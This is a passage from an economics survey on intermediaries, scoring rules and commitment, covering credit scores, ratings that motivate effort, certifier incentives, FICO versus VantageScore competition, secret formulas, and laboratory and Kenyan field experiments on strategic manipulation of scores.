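The method also covers types that change over time. In one example, a buyer's taste in a first purchase helps predict her taste in a second, as when a customer buys a basic product and then an add-on. To control what he learns from the first purchase, the seller sells some buyers less than would be efficient and others more, and he treats buyers within some ranges alike.

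A decision maker who cannot commit may not need an intermediary. In *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2021), a firm that can't promise not to use purchase data offers fewer varieties than it would if it could. This limits what the firm can learn from a sale, because customers with different tastes buy the same product.

*Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) studies a monopolist who sells several goods in turn to a buyer whose values for them are related. With full commitment, the monopolist could gain by making later prices depend on earlier purchases. Without full commitment, the ratchet effect removes the whole gain, however weakly the values are related, and he does as well by posting the ordinary monopoly price for each good. This result can fail if the goods are substitutes, or if high values for one good go with low values for another.

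The condition on later decisions can be more or less strict, depending on what would make the designer change his mind. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies whether a regulator would keep to a limit on how far a firm may take a technology. The regulator can't say how likely the possible outcomes are, so it abandons the plan only for an alternative that is at least as good in every case it considers possible and better in at least one. Some plans fail even this mild test, such as one in which the transfers the firm expects decline as it approaches the limit, because the regulator would later want to level them out.

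*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) gives a similar simplification for long relationships. A dynamic mechanism can bring about an outcome exactly when a two-stage mechanism can, as long as the sender is willing to join before she learns her type and can't gain from undetectable misreports. If she refuses once, she gets only her outside option from then on. A designer who can commit only to today's promises might not be able to enforce that.

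### Scores with a long memory

Many firms buy scores that summarize a customer's past purchases and use them to set prices. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) studies a consumer who deals with one firm after another, each of which sees her current score. She buys less than she otherwise would to keep her score and future prices low, and the firms respond by charging less on average. The firms would profit most from a score that gives old purchases more weight than Bayes' rule would.

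*Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2017), an earlier draft, shows why. Each recorded purchase adds to the score, and its effect fades at a rate φ, so a lower φ means a longer memory. If the firms saw every record, they would use Bayes' rule to work out how quickly to discount old ones. Exactly one value of φ reproduces that result, and it is the model's fixed point.

From there, a slightly longer memory costs the firms almost nothing, just as a slightly flatter rule did in the one-feature model. It also makes the consumer hide less. Each purchase now affects prices for longer, but a score full of old purchases is a poorer guide to what she wants today, so each firm reacts to it less. The weaker reaction outweighs the longer effect.

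The firms can learn only slightly more than they do at the fixed point. Suppose the consumer's taste has a variance of 1 and drifts back to its average at a rate of 1, she discounts the future at a rate of 1, and the noise in the purchase records has a variance of 0.1. At the fixed point φ is 2.45, and the firms learn 57.06 per cent of the variation in her taste. The most they can learn is 57.10 per cent, with φ near 2.3. But they care about profit, and their profit from tailoring prices is highest when φ is about 1.45. Although they then learn only 55.5 per cent, her purchases follow her taste more closely and they earn about 3 per cent more from tailoring.

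Tailoring prices accounts for only part of firms' profit. Without tracking, the average price in the model is half the consumer's average willingness to pay. With tracking, it is lower, but always more than a third of average willingness to pay. When customers are willing to pay a lot, firms would therefore profit most from an uninformative score, while those customers benefit from being tracked.

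Consumers may lose that gain if the score is secret. A consumer who can't see her score takes a high price as a sign that her score is high and that prices will stay high. She expects to buy little in future, so she gains less from keeping her score down and responds less to the price, which lets firms charge more. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog Liberty Street Economics, Bonatti and Cisternas add that a consumer who knows about scoring but can't see her score can be worse off than one who has never heard of scoring. They conclude that telling people about scores without letting them see their own may do harm.

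### Ratings that make people work

A bank wants a score to be accurate, but a school that rates its teachers may care more about how hard they work. The two aims conflict. In Holmström's career-concerns model, nobody knows a worker's ability, including the worker. Employers pay her what they expect her to produce, so she works hard to look able. Once they know her ability, she no longer has a reason to work hard.

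*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2020) derives the rating that produces the most effort when the rater can commit to it. The best rating is a weighted sum of past results with no added noise, since noise makes wages less sensitive to effort. It combines the rater's own estimate of the worker's ability with a running total of past results that fades at the worker's discount rate. The rating therefore has a longer memory than Bayes' rule implies if the worker is patient, and reacts quickly to recent work if the worker is impatient.

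The effect appears with three rounds of work. Output is the sum of effort, ability (variance 4) and noise (variance 1). Effort e lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2, and she values each round half as much as the one before. She makes no effort in the last round because employers pay in advance. Employers in round two see the output of round one, and the rater decides what employers in round three see.

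| Seen by employers in round three | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total effort | Remaining variance of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 0.511 | 0.222 | 0.733 | 0.44 |
| Latest output only | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| Latest output minus 0.108 times the first | 0.377 | 0.425 | 0.802 | 0.97 |

If employers see both outputs, they know a lot about a worker's ability before round two begins, so what she does in that round barely moves her wage. Hiding the first output makes her second-round effort matter more. Subtracting a little of the first output from the latest one goes further, because it cancels some of the information about ability in the latest output and leaves wages more sensitive to effort. A good first round then raises her next wage and lowers the one after. Hörner and Lambert compare this to the practice of judging people against their own previous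 year. Planners who set targets from past achievement also used people's records against them, which discouraged effort, but here the rater fixes the weight on past output in advance to maximize effort.

In this example, subtracting the first output gains almost nothing over hiding it, and the rating leaves employers with more than twice the uncertainty they would have under full disclosure. An employer who needs to know a worker's ability in order to assign her the right job should not want this rating.

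Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, extends the idea to workers whose talents are related, for example because they came through the same hiring process. A colleague's good result raises the market's opinion of a worker's talent, but it also suggests that her own good result came from talent and not from effort. Suppose two workers have talents with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, effort e costs e²/2, and there is one round of work before the market sets wages. With confidential ratings, each worker's employers see only her own rating.

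| Noise variance of output | Effort if everyone sees both outputs | Effort if employers see her output only | Effort under the best confidential rating | Weight on the colleague's output, relative to her own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.820 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.204 | +0.14 |

The best rating marks a worker down for a colleague's success, as relative rankings do, when output is a precise measure, but gives her some credit for that success when output is noisy.

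Yildirim finds that if ratings are public and the workers' costs are similar, full disclosure is best for the employer, which gives the efforts in the second column. Keeping ratings confidential therefore raises effort by 6 to 8 per cent in this example. The workers would rather have public ratings, because their average wage is the same under every rating system and confidentiality only makes them work harder. Yildirim sees the same conflict in disputes over pay secrecy, which employers tend to enforce and legislators increasingly restrict.

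## Choosing an intermediary whose promise holds

An intermediary helps only if senders believe it will follow its rule. If wimps suspected the waiter of passing on every order, they would all drink beer, even if he was following his rule. A designer therefore needs something that stops the intermediary from breaking its rule, and a way for senders to check that it hasn't.

Even a well-meaning intermediary is tempted to break its promise, because the score it announced is not its best estimate of quality. Its reputation, a published formula, a contract or a law can keep it to its promise, but each can fail.

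### What holds the intermediary to its rule

Whitmeyer argues that an intermediary has an interest in staying unbiased, because its services would otherwise be worthless, and that reputation can keep it unbiased. How strong the reputation must be depends on how often senders discover a breach.

Suppose the testing agency in the hiring example cares only about the employer's accuracy. Secretly showing him the raw marks lowers his loss by 0.020 a round. If applicants find out, they go back to distorting as they would with no agency, and he loses the 0.013 a round that the score was saving him. Let p be the chance that they find out in any one round, and let δ be the value of a gain next round relative to the same gain now. The agency keeps its word if

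pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.020/0.013 ≈ 1.5

If applicants always find out, δ has to be at least 0.6. If they find out one time in ten, it has to be at least 0.94. An employer who fills one post every few years is unlikely to meet the second condition, but an agency that scores applicants every day can. The weak point is p, the probability that applicants find out, because nobody outside sees what passes between an agency and its client. If no independent auditor ever checks, a designer should assume that p is close to zero and that reputation protects very little.

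When the agency publishes its formula, a sender who knows her features can recompute her score, so she would notice if the agency re-estimated the weights. She still can't tell whether the agency also sent her features to the receiver. To catch that, an auditor needs a record of every data transfer.

A contract can forbid the transfer, but the agency and the receiver would both gain by cancelling it once senders have acted. The senders are not parties to the contract, even though their behaviour depends on it. The contract will hold better if it gives senders a fixed payment for each breach, or if the agency has to delete the features as soon as it has computed the score.

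A law is harder to undo, but the people who write rules can also change them. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy mortgages from US lenders and package them into securities. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency announced in October 2022 that lenders would have to supply scores from two new models with each loan. In January 2025 it postponed the change indefinitely after industry feedback, and in July 2025 it decided to let lenders choose between one of the new models and the old one. A rule that keeps changing at the request of the firms it binds will have little effect on what senders expect. Long notice periods help because senders can rely on the current rule at least until the notice period ends.

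### Who pays the intermediary

Ball assumes the intermediary shares the receiver's aim. Whitmeyer defends a similar assumption by pointing out that the hiring firm usually pays the staffing agency, which therefore earns most by serving the firm. But many certifiers get their money from the people they certify.

In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that can commit to any disclosure rule. In a class of cases, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can keep much of the surplus.

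Suppose a product's value to buyers is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A negative value means buyers are better off without the product. Buyers can't judge quality and pay what they expect a product to be worth. A certifier can measure quality exactly, and sellers pay it a fee.

If the certifier publishes every measurement, a seller pays only when her product is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is 0.5, which a quarter of sellers pay, so the certifier earns 0.125 per seller. If it instead certifies everything worth more than 0 and publishes nothing else, certified products are worth 0.5 on average, and buyers pay 0.5 for each. The certifier can then charge a fee of 0.5, which half of all sellers pay, so it earns 0.25 per seller, the entire gain from trade.

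This certifier always keeps its promise, but it chose the promise for its own profit. Buyers cannot tell a product worth 0.1 from one worth 0.9.

But coarse reports do not prove bad intentions. A receiver with a yes-or-no decision needs only a pass or a fail. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) compares a profit-maximising certifier with a regulator who wants the market to be as transparent as possible, and finds that the regulator prefers the less precise test because it conveys more information to the market. *Coarse Grades* gives an example of coarse and exact labels used side by side. The US Department of Energy's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. A fee that takes most of the certificate's value to the seller is a better warning sign than coarseness.

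Lizzeri's conclusion weakens if measurement is noisy. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the certifier still prefers more noise, but it can't take the whole surplus, and certification still separates sellers roughly into those above and below the average. The paper also offers a reason why noisy ratings, such as those of companies' environmental and social records, remain common. Noise affects the fee and the number of firms that buy a rating, as well as how much the rating reveals, so more firms can end up buying a noisier rating.

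Credit rating agencies have a cruder problem, because the companies whose bonds they grade also pay them. An issuer can ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the most generous. A fee that depends on the intermediary's answer is a warning sign. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the largest agencies under which issuers of mortgage securities would pay for a review even if they then hired someone else. Senator Al Franken went further and proposed that a board assign agencies to issuers, but Congress dropped this from the Dodd–Frank Act in favour of more study.

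Some certifiers take bribes for a better grade. If a certifier reveals nothing, nobody has a reason to bribe it, but producers also have no reason to invest in quality. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) finds that a noisy disclosure rule can keep the certifier credible when the most dangerous bribes are ones that every producer would accept, because the rule makes honest certification more attractive to good producers. Producers then invest more than they would under full disclosure.

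Making the receiver pay is the obvious remedy, but it can give the intermediary a reason to obstruct transparency. Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that a certifier has this reason when buyers pay but not when sellers pay, since buyers who can learn about quality elsewhere don't need a certifier. When sellers pay, buyers also infer that a seller without a certificate has something to hide, an inference they can't make when they pay for certification themselves.

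For a designer who wants a score like Ball's, the safest arrangement is therefore to have the receiver pay the scorer a fee that is fixed before anyone knows the result, and to ban the scorer from interfering with other information sources that don't contain the raw features.

### What lenders see beside the score

A receiver who can see the features has no use for a score that is designed to hide them. Ball's main example of an intermediary is FICO, but US mortgage lenders see much more than a FICO score. Fannie Mae's *Requirements for Credit Reports* (2023) requires lenders to obtain a credit report for every borrower who has a credit record, and FHFA still requires reports from all three national credit bureaus.

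Fannie Mae doesn't rely on the score to judge risk either. Lenders submit applications to its software, Desktop Underwriter, which evaluates the details of the borrower's credit history itself and has not required a minimum score since November 2025 (*Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*). According to Fannie Mae's *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), the company replaced the score with its own assessment in 2000 because the assessment predicts repayment better. Fannie Mae still uses scores to set prices and inform investors.

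The software is therefore closer to a receiver who sees everything than to one who sees only a score. Fannie Mae could still commit to giving easily distorted features less weight than the data warrant. But Fannie Mae (2024) announced that it might update the risk assessment up to four times a year, instead of once or twice. If each update only fits the latest data, the weights will move towards the fixed point, as they do for any decision maker who keeps retraining.

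The investor who buys the resulting securities is most like Ball's receiver. He learns the borrower's score but never sees her credit report.

Features can also reach the receiver indirectly:

- **He sees some of the features.** Suppose the employer in the hiring example hears the score and also happens to see the quiz mark. The score gives the assignment a weight of 0.266 and the quiz a weight of 0.404. If an applicant's score and quiz are both 0.5 above average, her assignment must be (0.5 − 0.202)/0.266, or 1.12, above average. Nobody can fake the quiz, so it looks like a harmless thing to reveal, but it lets him work out the assignment exactly.
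- **The features take few values.** Three yes-or-no features with published weights of 1, 2 and 4 give eight different totals, so a score of 5 can only mean that the first and third are present. With equal weights there would be four totals, and a score of 2 would leave three possibilities.
- **The sender hands them over.** An applicant with an excellent assignment and an ordinary quiz gains by showing her marks, because an employer who sees both gives the assignment more weight than the score does. Once such applicants do this, he will think less of those who don't, as the dean did of professors who showed no evidence, so more of them will show their marks too. An agency can prevent this by not issuing certified copies of individual marks.

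The last of these leaks is hard to close in lending, because US law entitles consumers to copies of their own credit files. A designer should ask whether the receiver could verify a copy that the sender gives him. If he can't, he learns little from it, because she could have altered it.

### Explaining a score without undoing it

Ball's score works even though everyone knows the weights, but it would not work if the receiver also saw the features. Publishing a formula and revealing the features therefore have opposite effects here, although people often treat them as two degrees of the same transparency.

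| What becomes known | Effect on the score | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, to everyone | None, if there are several features with many possible values | US credit law does not require scorers to publish them |
| The main reasons for a refusal, to the sender | None, unless the receiver also learns them | US lenders must state them, and "your score was too low" is not enough |
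| The raw features, to the sender | None, unless she can pass on a copy that the receiver trusts | US and European law both give her access |
| The raw features, to the receiver | Removes the gain | No duty to explain a decision requires this |

The lender's duty to give reasons causes a practical problem. Scoring companies send lenders a short list of reasons with each score, and the lender can see from this list which features lowered the score. Where regulators allow it, the scorer can send the reasons directly to the applicant.

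In the European Union, people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles applied to a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The ruling does not prevent the use of a score, since the explanation goes to the sender.

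An earlier ruling affects who carries the duty. In December 2023 the same court held that Schufa, a German credit bureau, itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. A lender always follows a score that satisfies the obedience condition, so the law will probably treat a well-designed scorer as the decision maker.

### When scorers compete

Ball leaves open whether competing intermediaries could keep any of the gain from scoring. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Full disclosure helps buyers who would otherwise face a monopolist that hides too much, but it hurts a receiver who benefits from not seeing everything.

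A receiver can sometimes combine two scores to learn what neither reveals alone. The earlier score, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, gives 36 both to a sender with features of 70 and 40 and to one with 60 and 60. If a rival's score uses weights of 0.2 and 0.4, it gives the first sender 30 and the second 36. A receiver who buys both scores can then work out both features exactly. With more features he would need more scores, but each additional one narrows the possibilities.

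The US mortgage market is now a test of a different effect of competition. For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only one credit-scoring model, Classic FICO. The three credit bureaus own its rival, VantageScore, so they compete with FICO while supplying the data for its scores. In September 2026 FHFA opened the newest version, VantageScore 4.0, to all approved lenders. Lenders can choose between the two models for each loan but must use the same one for every borrower on it.

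VantageScore's share of securitized mortgages rose from 5 per cent in September to more than 20 per cent in October, according to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). Lenders' interest in the score exceeds its share of securitized mortgages. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of the conventional applications lenders created in Fannie Mae's software in September included a VantageScore.

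FICO's newer model is some way behind. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) gives a timetable that starts with a pilot in December 2027, though FHFA says the dates may change.

The lender is the receiver when he judges a borrower, but the sender when he sells the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. He then wants the loan to look safe, because a higher credit score lowers the fee. Until the end of September he had to deduct 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee, because FICO and VantageScore use the same range of numbers but a given number doesn't mean the same thing in both. Since 1 October the same fees have applied to both scores without a deduction. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, one of the largest lenders, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The Korea Daily's *Mortgage Credit Scoring*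 (2026) reports that the company now obtains both scores and uses the higher one.

Choosing the higher score distorts the evidence even if the borrower does nothing. Suppose the two scores measure the same thing on the same scale, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 20 points. The higher score is then too high by 11 points on average. Its average squared error is the same as a single score's, but its errors tend to make loans look safer than they are.

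If every lender picked the higher of two scores and the buyer knew it, he could subtract 11 points. The remaining error would have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which is smaller than with a single score but larger than the 14.1 he would get by averaging the two. The harm depends on how much lenders differ, as it does with borrowers who distort a feature. If half the lenders pick the higher score, the other half use only one, and the buyer can't tell them apart, his best correction is to subtract 5.6 points from every score. He then overrates the loans of lenders who pick by 5.6 points and underrates the others by the same amount, so the others have a reason to start picking too.

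Investors already worry about this, according to The Korea Daily. It also cites the consulting firm Milliman, which found that loans with a VantageScore carried interest rates up to 0.2 percentage points higher during the trial period than loans with a similar FICO score. One would expect such a gap if the market treated a VantageScore as weaker evidence than the same FICO score. But only 50 lenders took part in the trial, and they may have had different borrowers.

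Choosing among credit reports may have a similar effect. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports a Bank of America Securities analysis that found using two credit bureaus instead of three raises consumers' scores under either scoring model. FHFA has said it will allow two bureaus at some point but still requires three.

One remedy was FHFA's original plan to require both scores, which would have removed the choice between them. Another was the 20-point deduction, a rough correction for the difference between the models. Since July 2026 investors have also had past scores from both VantageScore and FICO's newer model for loans going back to 2013, so they can estimate how a given score on each scale relates to default. Raising fees for everyone would be a poor remedy. In *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice*, Rossi (2026) analysed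 200,000 loans and found that higher fees could push borrowers with scores between 660 and 740 towards government-insured loans and those above 760 towards private investors.

There is also a case for competition, because a single scorer can withhold information, which makes the receiver more accurate, but can also overcharge. Bill Pulte, the director of FHFA, says that FICO has raised its price per score by 1,800 per cent since 2020, and Ball notes that the company had about 90 per cent of the market and faced lawsuits alleging that it had colluded with the credit bureaus. One way to keep the accuracy without the overcharging is to have firms compete to compute the same published formula. They would compete on price and service and could not win customers by giving higher scores, but nobody would have much reason to improve the formula.

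### Secret formulas

A scorer that hides its weights makes it harder for senders to game the score. Ball argues that this helps only if it discourages all senders equally.

Suppose a share s of senders know the weight on a feature, and the rest think it counts for nothing and leave it alone. Write μδ and σδ for the mean and standard deviation of distortion ability, and assume that knowing the weight is unrelated to ability. The variance of distortion is then proportional to

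sσδ² + s(1 − s)μδ²

With a published formula it is proportional to σδ². For any s below 1, secrecy therefore makes distortion more uneven whenever

s > σδ²/μδ²

In the hiring example with an average ability of 8 and a variance of 10, the dividing line is 10/64, or about 16 per cent. If half of applicants have learned the weights, total distortion halves but its variance rises from 10 to 21. If the agency left its weights unchanged and the employer kept following the score, his loss would rise from 0.329 to about 0.38, more than the 0.343 he would lose with no agency.

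The receiver can subtract the average distortion only when everyone knows the weights. When only some people know them, that distortion becomes a difference between people. Keeping the weights secret is therefore most dangerous for features that nearly everyone could distort easily and about equally, such as an essay or a coached interview.

FICO publishes the rough importance of five groups of factors, such as payment history and the amounts owed, but not the formula. People have learned to work on their scores anyway. Ball quotes Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, who told Bloomberg in 2017 that the models may no longer indicate what they used to because people are "working hard" to raise their scores.

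Signs that a secret formula has leaked include a market in paid advice and groups of applicants whose scores rise without any change in their later performance. Publishing the weights then removes the advantage of those who bought advice. It also lets senders check that the agency has not changed the weights, which they can't do while the formula is secret.

### Binding the decision or choosing not to know

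A receiver may be able to do without an intermediary if a statute or software fixes his decisions. Ball suggests that receivers who are entrenched monopolists can reasonably be modeled as bound by rules. Since 1997 Texas law has guaranteed places at the state's public universities to students near the top of their high-school class. Anyone can check whether a university has admitted a student who qualified, but no one can tell when a receiver breaks a promise not to look at something.

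But because a binding rule is public, its bad decisions are visible too, and people press for exceptions. In 2009 the Texas legislature let the University of Texas at Austin limit automatic admissions to about three-quarters of its places for Texas residents. A rule written into software is only as binding as the arrangements for changing it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set their fees by a published grid, a binding rule based on the score, but in 2026 a 20-point deduction went to zero in less than a month. A designer should find out who can change the code, how much notice they must give, and whether a change can affect people who have already acted.

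The other substitute is for the receiver to limit what he can observe. Ball mentions a 1995 result by Crémer in which a principal prefers less accurate monitoring because it makes her willing to carry out a threat. Suppose a customer deals with a supplier who is equally likely to be capable or incapable. A capable supplier delivers on time only if he makes an effort, and an incapable one is always late. Next year a capable supplier will be worth 10 to the customer, an incapable one 0, and a replacement 6 on average.

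If the customer can find out whether her supplier is capable, she will keep a capable one even after a late delivery, because 10 is more than 6. He knows this and makes no effort. If she can't find out, a late supplier is worth at most 5 to her, so she replaces him. A capable supplier who values next year's business enough will then deliver on time. Not knowing whether he is capable makes her threat to replace him believable, but it also means she will dismiss a capable supplier whose delivery was late through bad luck.

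Ignoring a feature completely usually discards too much information for a receiver who wants to judge quality accurately. For the hiring example, the next table compares what the employer loses by keeping each promise with what he would lose by breaking it once without warning.

| Promise | Loss if he keeps it | Loss if he breaks it once | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only the score | 0.329 | 0.309 | 0.020 |
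| Follow the best binding rule | 0.326 | 0.303 | 0.023 |
| Ignore the assignment | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The temptation is about the same size for the score and the binding rule, but about twenty times larger for an employer who has promised to ignore the assignment. Applicants who believe him have no reason to get outside help with the assignment, so it becomes an almost perfect measure of quality that he has agreed not to use. Ignoring the assignment also leaves him worse off than using all the marks without commitment, which would give him a loss of 0.343. The promise makes sense only if he has another aim, such as sparing applicants the cost of distortion.

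Physical barriers make ignorance more believable. When an orchestra holds auditions behind a screen, the players can see that the jury can't see them. People judged by a college or employer that promises not to look at something usually have no way to verify that promise. The screen is usually meant to prevent bias, though, and it isn't a remedy for manipulation, because players can't change most of what it hides.

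Making a test optional does not achieve the same thing, because a college that lets applicants decide whether to send their scores still reacts to the scores it gets. Applicants with good scores send them, and the college can infer that the others probably scored worse, so the incentive to prepare for the test remains. That incentive weakens only to the extent that the college treats missing scores more generously than the evidence warrants, which requires a commitment of its own. A test-blind college does not look at anyone's scores. The University of California agreed to this for SAT and ACT scores in a 2021 legal settlement, so the applicants' side could go to court if the university broke the agreement.

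## Testing the design in the laboratory and the field

An intermediary improves decisions only if people behave roughly as the models assume. Senders must distort a feature less when it counts for less, receivers must follow a recommendation that is right on average, and both must believe that the intermediary keeps to its rule. Experiments have mostly tested these assumptions one at a time, and senders have matched them more closely than receivers have.

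### A mediator between two rivals

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the mediator that Hörner and colleagues designed for two countries on the brink of war. Two players divide 100 points. Each is strong or weak and knows only her own strength. If they fail to agree, they fight and only 70 points survive. Players of equal strength get 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one takes all 70.

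The experiment had 144 subjects, mostly Columbia University undergraduates, in 12 sessions. In half the sessions a player was strong with probability 1/2, and in the other half with probability 1/3. Every group played 20 rounds of direct talk, in which each player sent the other a message and then both named their demands, and 20 rounds with a computer as mediator. Players changed partners after every round.

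When half the players were strong, the computer proposed an equal split to two players who both said they were weak. If one said strong and the other weak, it proposed a 70 to 30 split five times out of eight and an equal split otherwise. If both said strong, it proposed an equal split half the time and otherwise ended the mediation, and the players fought. The rule stayed on a screen that everyone could see, so nobody had to take the mediator on trust.

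| | Direct talk | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admit it (half are strong) | 31% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admit it (a third are strong) | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that reach peace (half are strong) | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Pairs that reach peace (a third are strong) | 49% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the mediator as to a rival, which is the effect confidentiality should have. But peace was no more common with a mediator.

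### Why honesty did not bring peace

If everyone is honest, the best mediator leaves a strong player who is offered 50 indifferent between accepting and fighting. With these numbers, her opponent is then weak with probability 3/7. Making her strictly prefer to accept would cause more wars than necessary.

Now suppose that 40 per cent of weak players claim to be strong. The chance that a strong player's opponent is weak rises to 46 per cent, and fighting is worth 51 to her. Other strong players can work this out too. Once she expects them to refuse, her own acceptance matters only when her opponent is weak, and she would rather fight a weak opponent. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying, however rare, makes refusal her best reply, so the peaceful equilibrium requires complete honesty.

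Strong subjects who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. Given how much lying there was, the theory implies that they should have refused every one, so there was more peace than the equilibrium predicted. Most subjects lost little by their mistakes. In these sessions, 93 per cent of subjects lost less than 5 per cent of their best possible payoff when they were strong, and 64 per cent of subjects lost less than 5 per cent when they were weak.

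When a third of players are strong, the mediator hides nothing and this problem doesn't arise. Instead, strong players often reported that they were weak and then refused whatever the mediator proposed. They lost nothing by refusing, since a strong player gets 70 from a weak one by agreement or by force, but the weak opponent lost the 30 she would have kept under an agreement.

Casella and colleagues suggest giving players a strict reason to follow the rule, even if this lowers the theoretical chance of peace. They work out a simpler rule for the case where half of players are strong. The mediator always proposes 70 to 30 when only one player claims to be strong, and when both do, proposes an equal split one time in five. The predicted rate of peace falls from 87.5 to 80 per cent. But a strong player offered 50 now knows that her opponent also claimed to be strong. If she expects other strong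 players to accept, she should accept too unless more than three-quarters of weak players lie.

If 40 per cent of weak players lied, everyone else was honest and strong players accepted only when it benefited them, there would be peace 61 per cent of the time under the simpler rule and 42 per cent of the time under the theoretically best rule. This is only a calculation, because nobody in the experiment played under the simpler rule.

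The experiment also included human mediators, who could propose whatever they liked. They earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 20 for a rejected one and 40 for walking out. With them, peace fell to 50 per cent when half the players were strong and to 40 per cent when a third were. In the first case, human mediators walked out 36 per cent of the time when both players said they were strong, while the computer did so half the time. This fits the claim that a mediator has to be able to commit to giving up, but the comparison is imperfect because players facing a human mediator did not know what rule the mediator was following.

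### Noise, promises and suspicion

In the conflict game, each player is both a sender and a receiver. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) ran an experiment closer to the bank and the borrower, with one informed sender and one receiver. According to Casella and colleagues, the only equilibrium without a mediator had uninformative messages. The mediator garbled messages by a rule that allowed senders to be truthful, though it was deliberately not the best such rule. With the mediator, senders told the truth more often and payoffs rose moderately, but by less than the theory allowed.

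Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied how firmly a promise about information binds the sender. The receiver guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with one red and two blue balls and earns money for a correct guess. The sender earns money whenever the guess is red. She first announces how she will report each colour, then sees the ball and may revise her report. The announced rule applies with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, and both players know the probability.

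In theory, holding the sender to her rule more often should make her reports more informative if she can lie, and less informative if she can only keep quiet. Behaviour moved in both predicted directions, but some senders acted as if the strength of the commitment made no difference, so they revealed too little when they could lie and too much when they could not. The sender here chooses the rule for her own benefit, so she is more like a certifier paid by sellers than an intermediary who shares the receiver's aim.

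Trust in the source also matters. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* studied managers who could base a decision on market prices, which condense what many traders know into one number, much as a score does. The managers relied too little on the prices when some traders were trying to manipulate the market. They also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation that wasn't happening.

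A receiver who sees a manipulable feature directly can be slightly too cautious about it without being worse off, provided senders expect the caution. In the one-feature example, with k equal to 1 and no correlation, any weight between 0.49 and the fixed point of 0.68 gives a lower loss than the fixed point. Such caution unintentionally provides part of the benefit of an intermediary. If an experiment finds only a small gain from a score, this caution among receivers who see everything may be the reason.

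### Paying people to game an algorithm in Kenya

The largest field test measures how senders respond to weights. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi and gave it to 1,557 people. It imitates the apps through which many Kenyans borrow, which record how a customer uses her phone and use that data to compute a credit score. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending, so the app paid cash to people whose phone use made them look like a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

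The researchers needed to know how hard each behaviour is to fake. They measured participants' natural behaviour in weeks when everyone got a flat payment and had no reason to change anything. In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. Some participants instead lost money for each action. Because the app assigned offers at random, any difference in behaviour between the groups came from the offers.

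As in Ball's model, the cost of shifting a behaviour rises with the square of the shift. If shifting it by d costs cd²/2, a payment of one US cent per action leads a person to add 1/c actions. The online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gives estimates of c for more than 60 behaviours, and the next table shows a few of them.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
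|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Texts received on the busiest day | 3.47 | 0.3 |

A designer guessing which behaviours are easy to fake would probably rank some of them correctly but misjudge how much they differ. Texts, for example, are about 14 times as easy to add as calls. In the 2020 version, manipulation was also about 10 per cent easier for people who called themselves good with technology, and 2.5 times as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for one at the 10th. These differences between people are what make distortion harmful in the models of Ball and of Frankel and Kartik.

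The researchers then trained two linear rules for each target. One came from LASSO, a standard method that fits the data as they stand and keeps only a few features. The other used the estimated costs to minimize the error that would remain after people had responded to the rule, so it is an empirical version of the best binding rule. In the last phase, participants earned up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as the target type. Some knew only the target, while others also saw the formula, with sliders that showed what each change in behaviour would earn them.

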